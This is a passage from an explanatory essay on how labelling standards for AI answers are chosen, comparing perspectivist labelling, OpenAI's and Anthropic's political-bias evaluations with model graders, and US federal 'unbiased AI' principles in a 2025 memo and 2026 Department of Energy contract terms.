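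Because issues differ, a labelling team has reason to choose between fixed and indexed labels issue by issue rather than for a whole dataset. Graders might accept a fixed label for a reply that encourages robbery but not for one that condemns euthanasia. The team should also be careful about asking whether a grade is "correct for everyone", because the answers may partly reflect how tolerant the graders want to seem. A more specific question would be whether Ana would accept a product that grades by Ben's standard for users who share it.

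### What keeping every label leaves open

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* supports keeping graders' differing labels, but argues that researchers who do so often avoid the moral questions this raises. They may not say whether a task has a correct answer, whose views should determine it, or whether some views should count for more. They also tend not to state the limits of acceptable disagreement. If a team never defines hate speech, the graders' labels define it, and people treated unfairly as a result have no written rule to contest.

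The paper also argues that personalisation may not solve the problem, because someone has to decide when it is appropriate. Adapting a scientific explanation to a student's level helps, but adapting an answer to fit misinformation the user believes can do harm.

The paper's more technical criticism was that most evaluations still used merged labels, partly because researchers lacked other ways to score a single output. Later work has made more progress on this. The 2025 Learning with Disagreements task scored systems on each annotator's labels, and Guerdan and colleagues developed a way to use several acceptable labels from one grader. Sirotkina trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults. It predicts which political and social groups will view an image more favourably, rather than giving the image one score.

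That is useful to a researcher who wants to know how an image divides its audience, but an editor deciding whether to publish the image still has to choose which groups' reactions matter. Sirotkina describes strong perspectivism as the view that correctness is relative to groups, but that definition doesn't specify which groups count or what to do when members of a group disagree.

Sometimes a team can avoid the choice by changing the output. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* points out that if one person wants a reply that doesn't discriminate and another wants a concise one, a single reply can satisfy both. The model could advise the daughter to tell her father soon and honestly, and suggest another way to honour the occasion. If Ana and Ben both call the new reply respectful, the team can send it without deciding who was right about the old one. This won't work if one standard requires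 something that the other prohibits.

### Who sets the standard for political answers

People often disagree about what counts as a fair political answer, and developers and the US government have recently published standards for such answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a valid reason.

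OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It also used these answers to develop the rubric and check the grader, yet they didn't receive a perfect score. Either the grader wrongly marked them down, or the rubric is stricter than OpenAI's own idea of a good answer.

According to OpenAI's post, the model may match a user's tone, but its facts, reasoning and coverage should stay neutral. Covering only one side is a fault if the topic has multiple "legitimate" viewpoints and the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer. The word "legitimate" limits which standards count, but the post doesn't specify which viewpoints qualify.

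Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for help with the same topic from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two responses are equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses. Its verdicts on even-handedness matched GPT-5's in 92 percent of cases and another Claude model's in 94 percent. Human graders in a similar test agreed with one another in 85 percent of cases.

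The models may therefore apply the criteria more uniformly than people do, but not necessarily as people would want. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. The graders interpreted the criteria differently, as two people might.

GPT-5 also looks different on the two tests. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier ones. On Anthropic's test, GPT-5 scored 89 percent for even-handedness, while two Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored between 94 and 97 percent. Both results could be accurate, because the tests use different prompts and criteria. Each developer also used its own model as the main grader, which is a reason for outside checks.

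Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against what it called "woke AI". In July 2025, an executive order had set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", models must not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

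*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the principles. Agencies must collect documents from vendors, such as usage policies and summaries of a model's training and test results, and may ask for the results of bias tests. The memo fixes the wording of the standard but gives no rubric or pass mark, so two agencies could disagree about what counts as an ideological dogma. The order's title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, names a concern of one political side, although the principles prohibit slant in any direction.

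The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the principles into contract terms. It requires tests for bias before officials use a system, suggests pairs of prompts as one method of independent testing, and warns vendors that they could lose a contract if they don't comply. It defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes", but people often disagree about what is unfair.

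| Source | Who grades | What is fixed | What varies with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 thinking | Five faults; neutral facts, reasoning and coverage | Tone; one-sided answers on request |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with other models as a check | Three criteria for both sides of a pair | The side the model argues on request |
| Vought | Agency officials, using vendors' documents and tests | Two principles | Judgments the user asks for or can readily see |
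| Department of Energy | Department officials, using vendors' documents and tests | The same principles, as contract terms | The same exception |

None of these standards makes a grade depend on the assessor. A one-sided case against rent control may be acceptable if the user asked for it and a fault if she didn't, but everyone who grades that request and answer should reach the same verdict. An objectivist can accept this variation, just as she can accept a higher standard for replies to grieving users. Anthropic goes further by letting customers who build products on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy. The policy then determines which standards are admitted.

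The public has a limited role in these documents. OpenAI took topics from the major US party platforms, but identified the five faults by analysing its models' answers. Vought requires agencies to let their staff report violations, but those reports don't decide whether a violation occurred. In a study that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, Andrew Hall and two coauthors instead asked users to judge the slant of models' answers. Users overwhelmingly perceived some popular models as left-leaning, and more of them trusted the answers when the researchers prompted models to be more neutral. Like deaf users' reactions to a reply, these findings describe the users and don't settle whether the answers are slanted.

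### The case for one public standard

A common standard makes results comparable. In the earlier example, model X beats model Y 90 to 85 percent on Ben's standard but loses 60 to 80 on Ana's original standard. If X's developer reported its score on Ben's standard and Y's developer reported its score on Ana's, X would appear to lead by 10 points, which is wrong on either standard. A buyer could prevent this by requiring both developers to use the same standard. Requiring both developers to report scores on both standards would also work, so comparability alone doesn't justify choosing one standard.

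Accountability is a stronger reason to choose a single standard. A vendor that can lose a contract for biased answers should know in advance what counts as biased. If correctness depended on the assessing official, the same answer could breach the contract under one official and comply with it under another. A published standard also gives people something specific to challenge if they think it treats them unfairly. The standard provides these benefits only if it is detailed enough to apply. The word "neutral" alone leaves a vendor guessing. Anthropic, by contrast, has released its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat its test and criticise it.

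One can publish a standard without claiming that it is the only correct one. A court can fairly fine a driver for exceeding a speed limit of 50, even though nobody thinks 50 is the only reasonable limit. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* quotes Edenberg and Wood's similar point that free societies find fair terms of cooperation without everyone agreeing on moral questions. An objectivist could support a published standard as the best available estimate of what is right, and a relativist as a workable rule for people who have to share a system.

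A large buyer can still make one standard dominant. If developers train their models to satisfy federal contracts, other users may get models shaped by the same standard, even if the government never claimed it was right for them. An expiry date offers some protection because it forces someone to reconsider the standard. Vought's memo, for example, lapses in December 2027 unless his office decides otherwise. As with a rubric, labels should therefore record which version of the standard was used, such as "neutral under the December 2025 memo".
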